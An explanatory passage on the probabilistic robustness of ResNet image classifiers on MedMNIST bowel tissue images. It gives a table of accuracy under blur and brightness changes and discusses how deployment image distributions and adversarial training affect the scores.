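In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilistic robustness of two networks on the bowel tissue images in MedMNIST. The table shows the average probability of a correct answer under five of the changes they tested. For comparison, the figure for ResNet-18 on clean images was about 91%.

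| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Altered colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-50 was better than the other network on clean images and clearly better on out-of-focus ones, but it had almost no advantage on images with motion blur. The results come from one type of tissue and two similar networks, so they don't show which designs are robust in general.

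Training can improve both probabilistic and worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven datasets of ordinary images. Adversarial training usually raised both kinds of robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. Methods designed for probabilistic robustness preserved more of that accuracy but protected less against the worst case.

The result depends largely on the chosen distribution. Suppose that a classifier is right about 90% of sharp images and 40% of blurred ones. The classifier would be right 89% of the time at a hospital where 2% of images are blurred, but 75% of the time where 30% are. The severity of the blur also matters. The bowel tissue study doesn't give the range of severities, so a reader can't tell whether the 40% is for slightly blurred images or for ones that a pathologist would reject.

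*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this by learning the distribution of changes from data instead of fixing it in advance, which gives a more conservative score. A hospital could also measure the blur in its own images, but even if it found no severe blur in 3,000 of them, up to one image in 1,000 could still be severely blurred.
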